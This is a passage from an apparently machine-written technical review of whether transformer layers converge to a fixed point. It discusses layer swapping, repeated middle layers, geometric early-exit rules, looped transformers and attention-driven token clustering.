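Deleting a layer removes its whole update, but swapping two layers makes little difference if each layer's update depends only weakly on the other's. Swapping can therefore be harmless even if the two layers compute completely different things.

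For example, suppose the state is (1, 0, 0). One layer adds the first coordinate to the second, and another adds it to the third. The result is (1, 1, 1) in either order. But if both layers use the second layer's weights, the result is (1, 0, 2).

#### Replacement and interchange

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) measures the effects of interchange and replacement separately. Interchange swaps the positions of two layers, while replacement copies one layer's weights into the other's position, so that the same map runs twice. For each change, Garcia computes the KL divergence between the original and new predictions. Either layer can replace the other, so he uses the larger of the two divergences for replacement.

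Most adjacent layers in GPT-2 Medium can replace each other fairly well, but those in Qwen3-8B generally can't. In GPT-2 Medium, replacement divergence was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 adjacent pairs and 2.60 for the other, which was the first pair. In Qwen3-8B, the average over adjacent pairs was 1.13, even after excluding three pairs with non-finite values. Replacement was at least as disruptive as interchange in every comparison, and the gap grew during training in two Pythia models.

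The difference matters for deciding which layers to remove. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 7, chosen using CKA, raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting layer 17, chosen using interchange, raised it by 2.5%. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacement and interchange led to equally good choices, although interchange had the lower divergences there too.

#### Repeating the middle layer

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They altered whole stretches of middle layers in Llama 2 7B without retraining it: they skipped the layers, reversed or shuffled their order, ran them in parallel on the same input, or replaced them all with copies of the centre layer.

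Skipping, shuffling or reversing the middle layers, or repeating the centre layer, reduced performance, and the loss grew as more layers were affected. None of these changes would matter if the state were at a fixed point shared by the middle layers. Shuffling did relatively little damage, and reversing did less than skipping. Repeating the centre layer was by far the worst and quickly reduced the model to guessing.

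The failure of repetition is good evidence against the idea that the middle layers all apply roughly the same map and gradually settle. One likely reason is that a layer run repeatedly keeps writing in similar directions, so the sum of its contributions grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. In the orthogonal-update baseline, the sum grows only with the square root of that number.

Running the parallel layers several times, using their average output as the next input, improved the results. The best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to the number of layers in parallel. Averaging is a simpler explanation for this than refinement. The average of M layer outputs is the input h plus 1/M of the sum of their updates, so it takes about M repetitions to add as much as the original layers did.

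Layer order mattered most for mathematical and reasoning tasks, so the layers must do some work in sequence, even if changing their order leaves many everyday predictions intact.

### An exit rule for ordinary transformers

In *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point*, Gu, Qiao and Luo (2026) argue directly that ordinary language models converge on a fixed point across layers. They compare the pass through the layers to fixed-point iteration and ask when it can stop. They find large, erratic updates in early layers, then a very sharp transition to small updates that point in similar directions.

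Their method tracks two numbers at each layer:

1. The normalised length of the update, which is small when the layer changes little.
2. The cosine between this update and the previous one, which is high when the stream keeps moving in the same direction.

When both measures suggest convergence, the model skips the remaining layers. The check needs no training or changes to the architecture. The computation it requires grows with the width of the stream but not with vocabulary size, whereas a method based on output confidence needs a prediction at each layer it checks.

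On question answering and commonsense reasoning, the rule cut computation in Llama 2 7B and 13B by 30% to 35% and kept over 98% of the full models' accuracy. According to the plain-language summary of *Detecting the Semantic Fixed Point*, this works because the model has settled on its answer and is just carrying it forward.

#### Small steps without convergence

Short updates are not enough to conclude that the layers converge on a fixed point. In the orthogonal-update baseline, each unrelated update turns the state by only about 10 degrees by layer 32, yet the states after layers 8 and 32 are 60 degrees apart, because their cosine is √(8/32) = 0.5. The baseline never converges, because each doubling of the number of layers turns the state by another 45 degrees, even though the individual turns keep getting smaller.

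If every layer uses the same amount of compute, saving 30% to 35% means stopping about ten or eleven layers early in the 32-layer model. In the baseline, the state at that point would still be about 35 degrees from its final direction.

The sharp transition, like the abrupt drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, is better evidence that something changes. The aligned updates are also informative because they contrast with the opposed updates in several other model families. However, that opposition is weaker in late layers, and Patrawala and colleagues did not test Llama 2.

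#### Aligned steps can still lead elsewhere

Short updates in the same direction can still move the state a long way. Suppose the state is (10, 0) and each of the next ten layers adds (0, 1). Every update is at most a tenth as long as the state, and consecutive updates have a cosine of 1. Both measurements could be read as convergence from the second of these layers onward, but the state ends at (10, 10), having rotated 45 degrees.

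Whether the state's direction has settled depends on the angle between each update and the state. An update that points along the state lengthens it without changing its normalised copy. The positive cosines between update and state in the second half of many networks suggest that updates there partly lengthen the state, but much of each update can still be at right angles to the state and turn it.

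The accuracy results add evidence that the prediction has settled, at least for the tasks tested. But different distributions can produce the same answer. In the Qwen 2.5 models described earlier, the logit-lens distribution remained far from the final one until late in the network. Accuracy can also stay the same if some answers become wrong while others become right, so agreement with the full model's answers would be a better measure.

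A further control would be to stop every question at the geometric rule's average depth. If that worked as well as the rule, the late layers might be unnecessary for these tasks. The rule's stopping points would reflect something specific to each input if the rule did better.

The savings may also be smaller in newer models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) estimates the maximum savings from early exit on MMLU and GSM8K, using an idealised method that chooses each token's exit layer. It cites studies suggesting that recent models spread semantic processing more evenly across their layers, which would leave fewer layers to skip.

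### Large final updates and damped overshoot

If the whole stack were converging on a fixed point, the last layers should make the smallest updates to the residual stream. In all 11 models that Lad and colleagues examined, the length of the MLP output instead grew with depth and peaked in the final layers. These updates could still shrink relative to the stream if the stream grew faster, but in Llama 3.1 70B the relative update size also rises in the last few layers.

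Lad and colleagues describe the end of the network as two stages. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become more common after the midpoint and peak at about 85% of depth. Neurons that lower scores are most common in the final layers. In some Pythia models, logit-lens predictions also become less certain near the end, so these layers may correct overconfidence even when the top token stays the same.

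A fixed point could therefore describe at most a stretch of layers before the final ones. The state might change little across that stretch and then change a lot as the final layers prepare the output.

Opposed updates could also mean that the stream settles by repeatedly overshooting its target. Suppose one coordinate starts at a signed distance e from its final value, and each layer multiplies that distance by −q, with q between 0 and 1. The distances are then e, −qe, q²e and so on, and each update is −q times the one before. With q = 0.5 and e = 1, the first three updates are −1.5, 0.75 and −0.375.

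If layers make damped overshoots around a fixed point, updates from neighbouring layers should oppose each other, updates two layers apart should point the same way, and the updates should shrink along the directions where they alternate. Patrawala and colleagues found that updates further apart were mostly at right angles or partly aligned. But the average cosine between whole updates can't show whether the alternating part shrinks.

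Alternatively, each layer may fully correct the previous layer's overshoot and then overshoot in a new direction. Neighbouring layers would then oppose each other and layers two apart would not align, but the sequence would not be settling. Researchers could distinguish these cases by taking the directions that one layer reverses and tracking them through the next several layers.

### Looped transformers

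Looped transformers apply the same block of layers several times, so a literal fixed point is well defined for them. Some have ordinary layers before and after the loop. Many feed the output of the layers before the loop into every repetition, which researchers call input injection.

Without injection, a contracting loop would take every text of a given length to the same set of states, which would therefore hold no information about the text beyond its length. Maps that aren't contractions can have several fixed points, but *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* proves that, under a technical assumption, a loop without injection almost always has only isolated ones, and finitely many if the states are bounded. With injection, the fixed point can vary with the text.

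#### Short steps within loops and jumps between them

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with three separate loops, one repeating layer 4, one repeating layers 5 and 6 together, and one repeating layer 7. They measured how the state changed from one repetition to the next.

These steps became much shorter within five to ten repetitions. The cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 in later training checkpoints, so the path kept turning by roughly 50 to 60 degrees per step. Such a path can still converge. For example, a linear map that rotates differences by 55 degrees and shrinks them by 30% makes the state spiral toward a fixed point.

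The jump from one loop to the next was much longer than the average step within a loop. Pappone and colleagues conclude that loops refine details, while larger changes happen between loops. The exact ratio of jump to average step is hard to interpret because it depends on how many repetitions are averaged. If each step is half as long as the last, the average over 20 steps is about a quarter of the average over five, which makes the ratio almost four times as large for the same jump. The loops also receive random noise, which may contribute to the jump.

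They use these measurements to decide when to exit a loop. They argue that a rule based only on step length can stop too early if the steps stay short but keep changing direction. Their alternative stops when the difference between consecutive steps has been small twice in a row. It preserved prediction quality over a wide range of thresholds, while the step-length rule lost quality at high thresholds. It was also faster than a rule based on KL divergence.

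Pappone and colleagues say that their signal drops when the curvature of the path stabilises, but this isn't true of a steady turn. If two steps have equal length s and cosine c, their difference has length

s · √(2 − 2c)

If two consecutive steps both have length s and the cosine between them is 0.5 to 0.65, the difference between them has length 0.84s to s. This length stays constant if the state keeps turning at constant speed, and falls only when the steps get shorter or straighter. Much of the advantage of using this difference could come from requiring two small values in a row, or from comparing different quantities at the same thresholds.

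#### Cycles of fixed points

Larger looped models give stronger evidence of literal convergence. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models on 256 GSM8K problems and used the state after 128 repetitions as an approximate fixed point. Three models approached it quickly: Huginn-0125, Parcae, and a version of Llama 3.2 1B converted into a looped model by further training. Ouro 1.4B, the only one without input injection, kept drifting.

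Convergence of the loop doesn't mean that its individual layers stop changing the state. Suppose a loop has two layers, B_1 and B_2, and x is a fixed point of the whole loop:

B_2(B_1(x)) = x

Suppose x is a fixed point of a two-layer loop, so B_2(B_1(x)) = x. If y = B_1(x), then B_1(B_2(y)) = B_1(x) = y. The state after the first layer is therefore also the same on every repetition, but it can be far from x. In larger loops, each layer likewise has its own fixed point, and the state goes through these points in the same order on every repetition.

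Once a plain residual loop without injection settles into a repeating cycle, the updates over one full cycle must add up to zero. If the loop has two layers, their updates are exact opposites. Layers that undo each other can therefore be part of a settled process in such a loop. An ordinary transformer runs through its layers only once, so it can't establish a repeating cycle.

Attention settles along with the states, because each layer applies the same weights to nearly the same input each time. Within each repetition, most of the models went through attention phases similar to those of comparable ordinary transformers. In the converted Llama model, the loop repeated the phases of the original middle layers. This shows that an ordinary model's middle layers can learn to converge, but not that they converged before the conversion.

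#### An illusion of convergence

Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer looped models with random weights to separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. Most designs reached a fixed point with input injection, but none did without it. The pre-norm design without injection appeared to converge because the cosine between its successive states was high. But its stream kept growing, so each repetition changed the stream's direction less than the last. Blayney and colleagues call this an "illusion of convergence".

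A single number can show the difference. Suppose each repetition multiplies x by ρ and adds 3:

| Repetitions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.94 | 3.98 | Settles at 4 |
| ρ = 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | Grows without limit |

With ρ = 1, the thirty-third step is only about 3% as long as the state, but x is no closer to a limit. The skip connection in an ordinary transformer also multiplies the old state by 1.

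For a whole state, the factor becomes a matrix A, and the relevant number is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Blayney and colleagues say a value below 1 is necessary for convergence. This is true of the linear part alone, but the layers can change the outcome. For example, if A is 1 and a layer repeatedly subtracts half of x and adds 3, x settles at 6.

A training experiment supports the view that A matters in practice. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single adjustable factor in small Parcae models trained with at most 16 repetitions. With a factor of 1, the stream kept growing and perplexity rose when they ran the model for more repetitions than in training. With a factor of 0.25, the stream, perplexity and attention phases stayed stable up to 128 repetitions.

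#### States that keep circling

Some states may never converge on a fixed point. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the Huginn model, describes states that appear to orbit when the prompt requires numerical reasoning. Blayney and colleagues searched for this behaviour in all tokens of the GSM8K test set and found it in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens without a system prompt. With a long system prompt, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of problems contained at least one such token.

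These numbers depend on how Blayney and colleagues defined "settled". They counted a token as settled if at least 90% of its recorded states had a cosine of 0.95 or more with the final state. A cosine of 0.95 allows an angle of 18 degrees, so a small, permanent orbit would count as a fixed point. They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and warn that the exact shares vary with them, though orbits were rare with every setting they tried.

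#### What the end of a loop leaves out

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) explains that a model can save computation near a fixed point, where further repetitions barely change its state. If training has taught the model to predict well there, it can reuse the keys and values from the last repetition with almost no loss. According to the paper, which repetitions training evaluates and how the input enters the loop both affect where the fixed point lies.

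But convergence doesn't show how the model found its answer. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) points out that once a loop reaches a fixed point, all later steps are identical and skipping them changes nothing, whatever computation led there. The paper reports on 64 looped transformers that all solved problems of the training length perfectly. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and from 10% to 95% among models that differed only in their random seed.

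The same limit applies to removing late layers from an ordinary model. If the answer stays the same, the later layers weren't needed for it, but the earlier layers could have reached it by collecting separate facts, refining a guess or following a sequence of steps.

### Whether attention pulls tokens together

Convergence can also mean that the states of different tokens approach one another, not just that one token's state settles over depth. A mathematical theory of attention addresses this possibility by treating tokens as points on a sphere and each layer as a step in their movement.

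In a simple version, attention copies the tokens' states without changing them, and the model adds its output to each state and scales the result to length 1. Suppose there are two tokens, and each puts a share w of its attention on itself and the rest on the other. Their new states point along

(1 + w)x_1 + (1 − w)x_2 and (1 + w)x_2 + (1 − w)x_1

Each layer multiplies the tangent of half the angle between two tokens by w. If the tokens start at right angles and w stays at 0.5, the angle falls to 53, 28, 14 and then 7 degrees over four layers. If w stays at 0.99, the angle is still 72 degrees after 32 layers. The tokens eventually merge in both cases, but a real network may have far too few layers for that to happen.

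The same happens with more tokens if they all lie on one side of some plane through the centre of the sphere. Such a plane always exists when there are no more tokens than dimensions and the token states are linearly independent. Each new state is a mixture of old ones with positive weights, so the region they occupy can only shrink. In a model where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the first token attends only to itself, and the others gather around it.

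Real layers don't meet these conditions. Their learned value matrices can push tokens apart. If the layer subtracted the average of the two tokens in the example from each token instead of adding it, they would point in opposite directions after one layer. MLPs can also separate states that attention has brought together.

Measurements in trained models don't show steady clustering. If all tokens were merging into one direction throughout the network, the effective rank of the states would fall toward 1. In the Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, it falls only near the end. The compression that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in middle layers comes largely from the state at position 0, which has a very large norm.

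Effective rank can fall without attention, so a fall doesn't prove clustering by attention. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained a six-layer network with no attention to fill in hidden symbols in random sequences with 16 possible symbols. When symbols were related only over short distances, effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the end. With longer-range relations, it did not fall.

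They conclude that the network discards information irrelevant to the task and keeps what is relevant. Their set-up can't support this, because the loss covers only hidden symbols, which enter the network as zeros, and without attention the visible symbols can't influence those predictions. The loss therefore doesn't depend on how the network represents visible symbols, but these are the states whose rank they measured.

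Haggi-Mani and Rish describe most layers as operating near a fixed point because the CKA between neighbouring states is high. But a layer that doubled every state would also get a perfect CKA score.

A better test for clustering would leave out position 0, scale the other states to length 1 and subtract their average at each layer. Researchers could then check whether the states form tighter groups with depth, and whether switching off attention in a few layers prevents this.
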